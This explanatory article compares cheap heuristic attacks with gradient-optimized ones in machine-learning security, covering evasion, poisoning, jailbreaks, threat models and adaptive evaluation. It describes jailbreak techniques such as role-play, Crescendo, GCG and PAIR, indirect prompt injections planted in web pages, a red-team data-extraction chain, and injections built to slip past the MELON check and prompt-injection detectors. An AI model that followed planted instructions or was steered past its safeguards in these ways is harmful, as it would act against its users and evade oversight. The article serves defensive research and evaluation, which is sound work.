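# Why cheap heuristic attacks often match optimized ones in machine learning security

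## What counts as a cheap attack, an optimized attack and a tie

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data and of defenses against them. Its early targets, in the 2000s, were spam filters and programs that detect computer worms. Researchers now also attack image classifiers, face-recognition services and chatbots, using methods that vary enormously in sophistication. Some need no mathematics, such as mislabeling part of the training data, adding random noise to a picture, or pasting in a prompt that somebody else posted online. Others use a complete copy of the target model to compute, sometimes for hours, the change most likely to make it fail.

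Crude attacks often do about as well as optimized ones, even though one would expect the optimized attacks to win by a wide margin. The right conclusion for a defender depends on what "crude", "cheap" and "about as well" mean, and each can mean several things.

### Evasion, poisoning and jailbreaking

Evasion means changing a trained model's input so that the model makes a mistake. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, gives a simple example. According to federal prosecutors, a New Jersey man wore various wigs to fool the face recognition of ID.me, an identity-checking service, and got it to accept fake driver's licenses as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud.

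Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker changes the training data so that the resulting model errs or misbehaves. For example, a spammer can send junk mail containing long runs of ordinary words. A filter trained on this mail learns to associate those words with spam and starts discarding legitimate email. Researchers demonstrated this attack in 2008.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give help that its developers trained it to refuse. For example, when a chatbot declines a request, the user asks it to play a character who has no rules and repeats the request to that character.

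### Threat models, gradients and access

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows, can change and can spend. The man with the wigs wanted to pass as other people. He didn't need to know how the model worked internally. He could change his appearance and his documents, and his budget was roughly the price of the wigs.

Standard frameworks, such as those of Vassilev and colleagues and of Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of poisoning, classify attacks by the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. Neither of these two includes the attacker's effort as a separate dimension, though older branches of security do. Cryptographers rate a system by its work factor, the effort needed to break it, and Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Risk Under Pressure* that tests of language models need an equivalent. The goal also needs to be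 specified more carefully than it usually is. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, propose a definition of jailbreaking in which the threat model includes the exact criteria for success and the range of harmful requests the attacker might make. Under this definition, two experiments with different requests have different threat models, even if they attack the same chatbot.

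Knowledge matters mostly because it gives access to gradients. To a classifier, a picture is a long list of numbers (about 150,000 for a modest color image), and the model turns them into a score for each possible label. The gradient of a score lists, for every one of those input numbers, how fast the score would rise or fall if that number moved slightly. An attacker who has the gradient knows which way to push every pixel at once. The simplest attack of this kind takes a single step:

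$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x S(x,t)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original picture, $S(x,t)$ is the model's score for the wrong label $t$ that the attacker wants, $\nabla_x S$ is the gradient of that score, and $\varepsilon$ is the most that any pixel may change. The attack changes each pixel by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the score.

Computing the gradient takes one ordinary run of the model (a forward pass) and one run in reverse (a backward pass), which Ehghaghi and colleagues count as about two forward passes. Changing 150,000 numbers one at a time and checking the score each time would take 150,000 runs. Attackers without gradients have better methods, but these typically still need hundreds to thousands of forward passes per example, according to *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues,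 2026).

A white-box attacker has full access to the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, and so can compute gradients exactly. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, but can still estimate gradients from repeated queries, or compute them on a substitute model and hope that the result transfers to the target. Many levels of access fall between these two, such as knowing the model's design but not its parameters.

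### Information and cost are separate scales

The terms "white-box" and "black-box" describe how much information about the model an attack uses. Both kinds include cheap and expensive attacks.

A gradient attack on an image classifier takes little compute because it uses the model's gradient. The one-step version takes about as much compute as three forward passes. *GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a black-box attack that goes through the pixels in turn and tries the largest permitted change, up and down, in every color channel. A single sweep over a 32-by-32-pixel image takes 8,192 queries.

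Gradient search for a jailbreak uses information from inside the model and takes a lot of compute. Computing the gradient is quick. On Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters, Ciosek and colleagues produced about five altered inputs per second with the one-step attack (12.6% of them worked) when they could adjust the internal numbers that stand for words. But a chatbot user can only type text, which changes by whole words or pieces of words. The gradient only roughly predicts the effect of such a change, so the attack has to test many candidate replacements at every step. For GCG, the best-known method of this type, *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023) reported an average of 1.8 hours and 72 gigabytes of memory on an A100 graphics processor. That figure is now outdated. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) puts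 a step of the same method at about 1.3 seconds on a newer H100 with more efficient code, so 500 steps take about eleven minutes, which is still much longer than trying a stock prompt.

The stock prompt is uninformed and cheap. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested an attack that picks at random from eight known ways to disguise a harmful request. Running it on 200 requests, with up to ten tries each, took half an hour to an hour on one GPU. Running ten steps of GCG on each of the same requests took three to ten hours in total.

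Expert human red-teaming (attacking one's own system to find its failures first) is uninformed and expensive. It is uninformed in the sense that the experts may know nothing about the target model's parameters and can work through the same chat window as any customer, although they know a great deal about how language models behave in general. The expense is wages, so a week of their work would seem almost free if cost were measured in computing operations.

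An attack devised by a human expert can take far more effort to find than to reuse. Once it works and becomes public, it is a stock prompt. Vassilev and colleagues describe one technique, Crescendo, that leads a chatbot by harmless-looking steps toward a forbidden answer. Its inventors first carried it out by hand, then automated it with a second language model. Some jailbreaks built with gradients can also be reused, because they work on models other than the one they were built on. So "cheap" can mean easy to invent or easy to repeat, and comparisons usually count only the effort of repeating a stock prompt but include the effort of inventing an optimized attack.

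A heuristic attack comes from a rule of thumb or random trial. An optimized attack comes from numerically maximizing a stated objective against the model, usually with gradients. This distinction is separate from both scales, so the expert is running a costly heuristic attack, while the one-step gradient method is an optimized attack that takes very little compute. Some methods are hard to classify, such as PAIR, in which one language model keeps rewriting a prompt in response to another's refusals. PAIR searches using feedback, but it need not maximize a numerical objective.

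In poisoning, the heuristic attacker flips some labels or stamps a fixed pattern on some pictures. Optimizing a poison is harder than optimizing an evasion attack, because a candidate poison's effect shows up only in a model trained on it, so the attacker has to solve or approximate a training problem inside the attack problem. Ties are interesting because they go against the usual expectation, stated by Cinà and colleagues, that fixed patterns need less computation but may be less effective and easier to detect.

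### What has to be equal before a tie means anything

Here, two attacks tie when they are about equally successful under the same limits on the attacker's changes and resources, and at least six such limits matter.

- Size of change. For images this is usually $\varepsilon$, the cap on how far any pixel may move. Random noise that matches a gradient attack only at five times the $\varepsilon$ has not tied with it. Jailbreaks have no equally natural measure, since a prompt can be any length.
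- Number of poisoned samples. Cinà and colleagues class attacks by whether they corrupt up to 10% of the training set, up to 30%, or more. Label flipping may need a large share to degrade a whole model, so a tie at 30% can hide a clear loss at 1%.
- Queries, meaning how many times the attacker may consult the target. A service that limits or watches its users makes these expensive in a way that a laboratory doesn't notice.
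- Computation. An equal number of steps does not settle this. In Ehghaghi and colleagues' setup one step of GCG evaluates 128 candidate prompts, while one step of the template attack submits one prompt. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) runs into the same trouble with "iterations": GCG and PAIR both used up their full budgets, but an iteration of PAIR involves generating a response and having it judged.
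- Skill. Downloading a script and inventing a new disguise are different jobs, even if both end in one submitted prompt.
- Access. GCG needs the model's parameters and a processor that can hold them. For a closed commercial model nobody outside the company has the parameters, at any price that a computing budget would show.

Few experiments match all six, and it's probably unreasonable to demand that they do, especially since skill has no agreed unit. But a comparison that matches queries and ignores computation measures something different from one that matches computation and ignores queries, so readers need to know which was matched.

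### Success over repeated attempts

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack goals achieved within a stated number of attempts. In jailbreaking, a goal is one harmful request, and a judge (a person, a rule or another model) decides whether a response counts as a success. The judge's errors can create or hide a tie. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, stress that the rate over $K$ attempts is a fraction of goals, not of responses. A request that the model refuses 89 times and complies with once counts as a full success.

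This makes $K$ very powerful. Suppose each attempt on a request succeeds with the same probability $p$, whatever happened on the attempts before. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$. Probabilities of independent events multiply, so all $K$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^K$, and the chance of at least one success is what remains:

$$P(\text{success within } K) = 1-(1-p)^K$$

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p = 0.01$, the chance that all $K = 90$ attempts fail is $0.99^{90}$, or about 0.405. The attack therefore succeeds at least once about 60% of the time, although the method is no better than it was at one attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues do the same calculation for 392 attempts, a number from a published jailbreak experiment, and get 98%.

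This assumes that the attempts are independent. The assumption fails completely if the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, since 90 identical tries are then no more likely to succeed than one. It also fails if each attempt draws on what went wrong before, as in PAIR, which helps the attacker, or if a provider suspends accounts after a run of suspicious requests, which helps the defender.

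The formula also holds only if every request has the same $p$, which is unlikely. If one request in ten succeeds with probability 0.1 per attempt and the other nine never succeed, the average chance on a single attempt is still 1%, but after 90 attempts the success rate has levelled off at about 10%, not the 60% the formula gives. Chouldechova and colleagues found that such differences between requests matter in practice. When they raised the randomness of a chatbot's answers, the average success rate on a single attempt stayed near 20% except at the highest settings, but success within 49 attempts rose because more requests went from almost no chance of succeeding to a small one.

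### What a tie could mean

A tie could mean that models are weak, that optimizers are weak, or that the comparison is poor. One near tie from Chouldechova and colleagues is consistent with all three. An earlier study tried 17 jailbreak methods on Llama 2 7B Chat, an openly available chatbot from Meta, and the best reached an 88% success rate with about 50 tries per request. Chouldechova and colleagues took that study's 160 published requests, sampled 50 answers to each at a high randomness setting with no jailbreak, and reached 83%.

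The model may be weak. In that case, whether it refuses a given attempt is partly chance, any method that allows more attempts will get through, and a defender can learn most of what matters from tests that use few resources.

A tie may instead mean that the optimized attacks are weak and add little to what chance already achieves. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) gives some direct support for this explanation. It found that GCG did not significantly outperform a greedy search without gradients when both used the same number of steps, number of candidates and starting point. If optimized attacks are weak, a better optimizer might soon far outperform the heuristic ones, so withstanding both of today's attacks is very little evidence that a defense is robust.

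The comparison itself may also be flawed. Different judges produced the 88% and the 83%, and some of the 160 "harmful" requests were questions that a chatbot could answer without breaking any sensible policy. If enough of the successes came from such questions, the two numbers are close because neither measures attack strength well, and a defender should conclude nothing about either attack from them.

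## The view that threat models should start from what attackers really do

Defenders have to decide which attacks to prepare for even if they can't tell why a crude attack works as well as an optimized one. Many people who run deployed systems would decide by looking at who is attacking, and they have yet to find a criminal who has used a gradient attack. They think a threat model should describe the access, skill and patience of real attackers, and that a gradient attack deserves attention in proportion to how likely someone is to use it.

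### Attackers who don't need to be subtle

In 2018 most papers on defending image classifiers assumed that the attacker receives a randomly chosen picture and may alter it only slightly, for example by at most $\varepsilon$ per pixel. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found these rules in well over fifty papers. They looked for a real product whose attackers would have to keep their changes invisible, and couldn't find a compelling one. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match has to get past a copyright detector, but the viewers want the stream to get through and will tolerate a cropped frame or a recording of a television screen. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning.

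The streamer is an example of what Gilmer and colleagues call a content-preserving attacker, who may change a picture in any way as long as it still shows what it has to show. They tested this kind of attack on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. The best defense for these images could withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and had survived many attempts to break it within that limit. Gilmer and colleagues ignored the limit and drew a line at a random angle across each digit. The attack used only the model's answers and needed a median of six queries to cause an error. If all digits were equally vulnerable, that median would mean each line had an 11 to 13% chance of success.

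In the "test set attack", an even cruder method, the attacker submits unmodified inputs until the model gets one wrong. Many of the defenses that Gilmer and colleagues reviewed had raised the model's error rate on such inputs, which made this attack easier.

The authors don't claim that sophisticated attackers are imaginary. Their argument is that stopping the simple attacker is a necessary step toward stopping the sophisticated one. Let $A(x)$ be all the versions of an input $x$ that an attacker may submit, and let $p(x)$ be the chance that a version drawn at random from $A(x)$ fools the model. Then

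$$p(x) > 0 \;\Longrightarrow\; \text{at least one version in } A(x) \text{ fools the model.}$$

A white-box attacker, who has a copy of the model, can also submit inputs with random lines if the threat model allows drawing lines. So a defense that fails against random lines also fails against this attacker.

Random attacks are also a useful check on gradient attacks. By 2018, researchers had shown that 18 published defenses were weaker than reported. The defenses had looked strong because the usual optimizers failed to find the models' errors. Random attacks don't use gradients, so misleading gradients don't affect them. If a random attack beats a gradient attack that is allowed the same changes to the input, something is wrong with the gradient attack.

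A model that withstands random trial can still fail against an optimized attack. If it errs on one permitted input in ten billion, random trial will almost never find the error, while following the gradient may lead straight to it. Gilmer and colleagues concede in a footnote that random changes affect models less than optimized ones do, and that training on random changes helps less. In a subsection of his own, one of them, Ian Goodfellow, argues that the share of inputs on which a model errs matters less than whether an attacker has a reliable way to find those inputs. For example, the one-step gradient attack produces a single point for each picture. That point is a zero share of everything the attacker may submit, yet most undefended models err on it.

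Researchers can measure the gap between attackers who use gradients and those who don't by giving both the same basic procedure. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) models an attacker who "doesn't compute gradients" as one who follows much the same steps as GCG but picks the candidate changes at random. A defender can therefore use the necessary-step argument to decide where to start, but whether it's safe to stop there depends partly on who is attacking.

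### Phishing pages, spam and a contest

At a seminar on machine learning security in July 2022, several attendees from industry said that "real attackers guess." Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) set out to check this in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. The six authors came from universities and from companies including Meta and the security firm behind Norton. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found no incident that involved gradients or adversarial examples. Such incidents might simply have gone unreported, so they then examined three cases from industry.

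The most informative study is of phishing pages, which imitate a well-known company's website to steal passwords. A security company gave the researchers data from its working detector, which uses deep learning. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023), which shares three authors with that study, describes how a commercial detector of this kind works. The detector compares a screenshot of the page with the genuine sites of many brands. It classifies a page as phishing if the page closely resembles a brand's site without being that site, and as harmless if it resembles none. Pages in between go into a queue for human analysts.

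In July 2022 alone, the detector that Apruzzese and colleagues studied was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing samples, which the researchers reviewed by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data, so they shouldn't all be counted as deliberate evasions. The researchers then looked more closely at a small subset of the rest and released screenshots of 100 "evasive" pages. These pages used decades-old tricks (cropping, masking parts of the page, stretching the logo and restyling the company's name), and the researchers found no sign that the attackers had used gradients.

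However, the sample has a serious limitation because it contains only pages the detector could not classify confidently, which are attacks that only partly worked. If an attacker had used gradients to push a page's resemblance score all the way down, the detector would have passed the page as harmless and no analyst would have seen it.

In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran detectors from the research literature on 451,000 real phishing sites, collected from an industry reporting service and covering July 2021 to July 2023. They then examined 6,000 of the detectors' failures by hand, including pages that a detector had missed outright, and identified 13 kinds of visible manipulation, such as recoloring a logo or writing "facebook" in capitals. Some attackers removed the logo altogether, or the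 login form that a detector looks for. Others imitated harmless logos closely enough to confuse a model's internal representation of them, which is more sophisticated but doesn't by itself require gradients. In separate laboratory tests, logo-based detectors were vulnerable both to the visible tricks and to computed perturbations. A phisher with the right skills could therefore have used gradient attacks, but recoloring a logo was enough to evade detection.

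For their second case, Apruzzese and colleagues looked at Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers. Each layer mixes machine learning with other techniques. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including those that send many queries to learn how the system responds, and few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. The system also doesn't respond immediately, and a spammer may not know which action triggered the response or whether a model was involved. An attacker therefore lacks the feedback needed to estimate a gradient from repeated queries.

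The third case was a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries, and the team in third place used 608. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. But the winners submitted last and the third-placed team submitted first, so a ranking by time would have looked quite different. A criminal who pays for labor might prefer the third-placed team's approach.

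Research papers rarely report how much money and human effort an attack takes. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed the 1,549 papers that four leading security conferences accepted from 2019 to 2021 and found 88 on adversarial machine learning. Three of the 88 gave a cost in dollars, and none of those figures included human effort. The researchers want threat models to account for the money and, above all, the human time an attack requires, and to describe attacks on whole systems. They also see value in defenses that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common.

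### Microsoft's red team

Microsoft has a team that attacks the company's own AI products, and by October 2024 it had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) draw eight lessons from this work in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*. The second is "You don't have to compute gradients to break an AI system". They report that basic techniques often work as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better.

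This is close to a direct claim that the two kinds of attack tie, so its basis matters. The lesson rests on the phishing study by Apruzzese and colleagues, the team's own experience, and two general arguments. The first is that gradient methods take a lot of computation and typically need full access to the model, which attackers don't have for most commercial systems. The second is that a model is usually one component of a product, and the most effective attacks often combine weaknesses in several components. The team reports no success rates and no product on which it ran both kinds of attack under equal limits. Its extensive relevant experience gives its testimony some weight, but nobody can check whether the attacks tie in the sense used here.

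In one case study, the team tested a model that accepts both pictures and text. The model usually refused to help with illegal activities when the request arrived as text, but often complied when the team put the instructions into a picture. Its safety training had apparently covered text better than pictures, and the team found this gap by trying a variety of techniques. Another operation combined several handwritten injections (instructions hidden in material that a model reads) to find a product's internal functions, generate a script that ran them, and extract private user data. Optimizing the input to a single model wouldn't have revealed that route.

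All this shows what is enough to break a product. It is weaker evidence of what criminals choose, because the team recommends simple techniques partly because it believes real adversaries are more likely to try them. Bullwinkel and colleagues offer one observation about that choice, which is that handmade jailbreaks circulate on online forums much more widely than the strings that methods like GCG produce.

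### How much access outsiders have

Few deployed systems seem to allow white-box attacks. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry between April and July 2023. In the most common arrangement (32.8%), third parties could submit inputs and see the outputs but could not access the parameters or the training data. Another 25.1% gave third parties no access. White-box evasion was possible for 4.1% of the respondents' systems, and black-box evasion for 34.6%.

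Query limits tended toward the extremes. Of all respondents, 36.5% allowed third parties no queries, 15.5% allowed fewer than 100, and 15.6% set no limit. Only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000, the range that eight of eleven published black-box evasion attacks needed. Grosse and colleagues conclude that research tends to be too generous to the attacker. That fairly describes typical systems, but the mismatch is smaller than it looks, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works where the limit is higher or absent, as about 24% of respondents reported.

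Poisoning research also makes generous assumptions about the attacker's access. Of 16 poisoning papers, 13 assumed the attacker could alter 10 to 30% of the training data. In the survey, 71.6% of respondents said third parties had no access to their company's training data. Many of these companies still took some of that data from public sources, where an outsider could have tampered with it first.

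Most of the survey's limits suggest that exposure is greater than reported. As the authors acknowledge, the answers cover only the channels that respondents knew about. The figures are for third parties, but the questionnaire grouped a company's clients with its employees, and a client can be an attacker. 48.1% of respondents fine-tuned models made by somebody else. If the original model is available for download, an attacker can use it as the substitute in a transfer attack.

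### Incidents in 2025 and 2026

Many of these studies predate assistants that browse the web for their users. An attacker can now plant instructions in a web page for these assistants to read, a technique called indirect prompt injection. In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for planted instructions in Common Crawl, an archive of billions of public web pages. It looked for known injection patterns and then, according to SecurityWeek, used its Gemini model and human reviewers to remove false positives. The remaining cases included pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, search-engine manipulation and some malicious attacks.

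Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes findings from Google, which mostly saw individual site owners running experiments or pranks without the advanced methods from recent research. One group of pages tried to make an assistant delete all the files on its user's machine, with an instruction so simple that Google thought it unlikely to work. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The security company Forcepoint investigated separately and also found no sophisticated coordinated campaign. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Forcepoint did find the same injection templates on several domains, which its researchers took as a sign of organized tooling, although copying a template takes little effort.

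This fits the practitioners' view, but searching for known patterns is a poor way to find new ones. Strings optimized with gradients often look like gibberish and may not match any known pattern. Google also didn't search social media, which it left for a later study.

Researchers have done little new testing of the broader claim that no real attacker has used gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which covers systems that detect network intrusions, repeats the claim and cites Apruzzese and colleagues for it, as Microsoft's red team did a year earlier. Because two of these three papers rely on the third, together they amount to roughly one piece of evidence.

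### From what attackers do to what defenders should assume

These observations cover only attackers whom somebody noticed. A gradient attack that worked perfectly would leave a misclassified input, and possibly nobody would complain. Apruzzese and colleagues accept this and write that real attackers may compute gradients. They call proving the absence of gradient attacks a *probatio diabolica*, a legal term for a proof that nobody can be expected to supply. They ask for research on forensics, meaning ways to tell from an input how somebody made it.

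Until such methods exist, the best available check is to collect attacks in different ways and see whether the findings change. In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied phishing messages that had passed every security layer at five companies over ten months and were found only because recipients reported them. They describe sophisticated evasion as increasingly common. Their analysis tool had to overcome cloaking, in which a site shows a harmless page to automated scanners and the phishing page to the victim. So attackers do put effort into evasion when they face good defenses, and at least some of that effort goes into keeping the detector from seeing the page. The study still covers only attacks that somebody noticed, but they were selected by recipients' suspicion instead of a model's uncertainty.

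Practitioners can also reply that they don't need to show that gradient attacks never happen, only that they are rare enough. Suppose a share $q$ of inputs comes from attackers who use a particular method. An ordinary model has accuracy $c_0$ on normal inputs and $a_0$ on attacked ones, and a defended model has $c_1$ and $a_1$. Averaging over both kinds of input, the defended model is more accurate when

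$$(1-q)\,c_1 + q\,a_1 > (1-q)\,c_0 + q\,a_0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad q > \frac{c_0-c_1}{(c_0-c_1)+(a_1-a_0)}.$$

A defense that loses 1 percentage point of accuracy on normal inputs and gains 19 on attacked ones reduces total errors once $q$, the share of inputs that are attacked, exceeds 5%. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a real comparison in which a defense against a ten-step gradient attack was worthwhile only if such attacks made up at least 7.1% of inputs. That seems far more than most services face. But the calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. If an error on an attacked input does a hundred times as much damage as an ordinary one, the threshold falls to well under 1%, and no one has incident records good enough to rule out attacks at that rate.

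Another difficulty is that $q$ depends on the defense. Attackers may use crude attacks only because those attacks work, and Microsoft's red team and its critics agree on this point. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that jailbreaking most models currently costs little, which explains why real adversaries usually avoid expensive attacks. If so, a defender who blocks every cheap attack on record has changed the conditions under which attackers chose those attacks. People who hold that only the strongest adaptive attack tests a defense start from this problem.

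Practitioners answer that the purpose of security is to make attacks harder, and that the threat model can be updated when attackers adapt. Microsoft's team recommends repeated rounds of attacking and fixing for this reason. The next easiest attack also won't necessarily use gradients. It could be another handmade prompt, or a route that avoids the model completely.

This answer is stronger when the attacker has to commit to a method first. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the defender then has a large advantage, because they can collect examples of the attack and train on them. In spam filtering, for example, each missed message does little harm, and the filter's operator sees thousands of them. The advantage is much smaller if a single failure is intolerable, or if attackers can download the model and practice on their own machines, where the defender can't see their failed attempts.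 In those cases, the first attack the defender sees may come too late to inform the threat model.

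## The view that only the strongest adaptive attack tests a defense

Many researchers who specialize in breaking defenses think a defense has passed a real test only if it withstands an attacker who knows how it works, has tailored an attack to it and has used whatever resources the attack required. It matters little to them whether anyone has encountered such an attacker yet. They reason that the first attack of a new kind may come too late to learn from, so the defender has to find it before an attacker does.

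### The enemy knows the system

The idea comes from cryptography. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. One of them, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An army can replace a lost key far faster than a cipher whose design has leaked.

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) apply the principle to machine learning. They think a defender can't reasonably count on hiding the design of a defense, even from a black-box attacker. The defender may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input qualify, but a fixed random vector added to every output doesn't, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected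 output from the one received.

The case for adaptive attacks follows from what a test can prove. Let $A$ be the set of attacks that the threat model allows, and let $s(a,D)$ be the success rate of attack $a$ against defense $D$. A tester can try only some list $L$ of these attacks, and

$$\max_{a\in L} s(a,D)\;\le\;\max_{a\in A} s(a,D).$$

A high value on the left proves that the defense is weak, but a low value proves only that the listed attacks failed. If the designer knew the list when building the defense, the left side can be close to zero while the right side is close to one. An adaptive attack narrows this gap because the attacker chooses it after seeing $D$. Carlini and colleagues consider a test without an adaptive attack "of very limited utility".

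They also recommend worst-case tests for systems that nobody is attacking, because random tests would almost always miss a very rare failure. If a capable person tries to cause the failure and can't, that is much better evidence that it won't happen by accident.

### Image defenses that fell to adapted attacks

The view became influential largely because of what happened to defenses for image classifiers. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses accepted that year at a leading conference, all of which their designers claimed were robust to white-box attacks. Seven worked mainly by making the model's gradient useless to an attacker, but inputs that fooled the model still existed. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partially, while staying within the limits each defense's designers had set.

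One of the six, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, with more ones for brighter pixels. A slight change to a pixel usually leaves the row unchanged and occasionally flips a digit, so the exact gradient gives no direction to follow. The designers built their own attack to handle this, and the model still classified 50% of the attacked images correctly. Athalye and colleagues kept the encoding in the forward pass but replaced it in the backward pass with a smooth function of roughly the same shape. Their attack reduced accuracy to 0% under the same limit on pixel changes.

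Another defense randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. Its designers wrote that an attack covering many of the random choices would be "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random choices, and accuracy on the attacked images fell from 32.8% to zero. The designers had wrongly assumed that any successful attack would need as much computation as the one they had in mind.

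By 2020, nearly all designers of image defenses tested them with adaptive attacks, up from almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got around all thirteen of the newer defenses they examined. The designers had often reused an attack adapted to an earlier defense without changing it to suit their own. The successful attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the designers had tried. Most of the effort went into finding the component on which the defense depended and choosing an objective that tracked success. Black-box methods sometimes maximized that objective better than gradients did. The strongest attack therefore doesn't have to be elaborate or require much computation, but somebody does have to think about the particular defense, which is why Tramèr and colleagues doubt that anyone can automate adaptive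 attacks.

A few defenses have survived. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reviews the same record and still counts adversarial training, in which the model trains on attacked images, as robust in practice, though with serious limitations.

### Twelve defenses for language models

In October 2025, fourteen researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere argued in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) that designers of language-model defenses had forgotten these lessons. The researchers found that most designers had tested their defenses only against a fixed list of old attack prompts or an unadapted generic optimizer. They then tested twelve well-known defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the researchers achieved rates above 90% against most of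 the twelve.

Their attacks all run the same loop, in which the attacker proposes candidates, scores them, selects the best and uses these to propose more. They came from four families:

- The gradient attack was GCG, the method that uses gradients to choose replacement words.
- In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model without safety training proposed an attack, saw the response and a score, and tried again, for five rounds. It did this in 32 separate sessions for each example, and training then adjusted the attacking model's own parameters toward whatever had scored well.
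- In the search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote promising earlier attempts and another model graded the results from 1 to 10. Each search could query the target up to 800 times.
- The human attackers were contestants in a public competition.

Nasr and colleagues picked the attacks they thought most likely to work instead of running all four against every defense. They used gradients against only one defense.

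Three of the defenses work through the prompt. Spotlighting marks the text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks on these two succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. The third, RPO, adds a passage that its designers optimized to block jailbreaks. Against it, the reinforcement learning attack had a 98% success rate and the gradient attack had a 96% success rate.

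Defenses that train a model on known attacks did no better. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, rose from a reported 2% to 96% under adaptive search. Attacks using reinforcement learning succeeded in every case against StruQ and Circuit Breakers, the other two defenses of this type.

Two more defenses rely on a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. One of them, MELON, runs an agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If the agent takes the same action again, MELON attributes the action to planted text. Without any information about MELON, the search had a 76% success rate against one model. Once the attacking model had a description of the defense, it found injections that took effect only in the first run, and the success rate rose to 95%. MELON relied partly on attackers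 not knowing its design, even though that design had been published, and Kerckhoffs warned against relying on this kind of secrecy.

The remaining four are detectors that screen text for attacks. The table shows AgentDojo results for these four and three other defenses. AgentDojo is a benchmark in which a simulated assistant uses email, calendars and similar tools. The fixed attack is a single template that comes with the benchmark.

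| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
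| Model Armor (detector) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The GPT-5 Mini results are probably the study's best argument for adaptive testing. The fixed attack scored 0% on this model even without a defense, so anyone who added a defense and ran the benchmark would have seen a perfect result that had nothing to do with the defense.

The same columns also show that the search usually fell well short of the headline 90% against GPT-5 Mini, where Spotlighting and PIGuard seem to have helped. Nasr and colleagues believe that a bigger budget would have raised these numbers, but they didn't try it. PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

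### What the human attackers achieved

The competition drew over 500 participants and offered $20,000 in prizes. In each of 40 challenges, an AgentDojo assistant had a legitimate task, and contestants wrote text that it would read while doing that task, trying to make it do something else, such as emailing a stranger. They could watch its reasoning and actions, then revise and resubmit. Nobody told them whether a defense was present. Shorter attacks earned more points, so contestants had a reason to keep refining an attack after it first worked.

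They beat every challenge, with 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON. This took many attempts. In the Prompt Sandwiching challenge, for example, only 0.2 to 0.3% of submissions against GPT-5 Mini worked.

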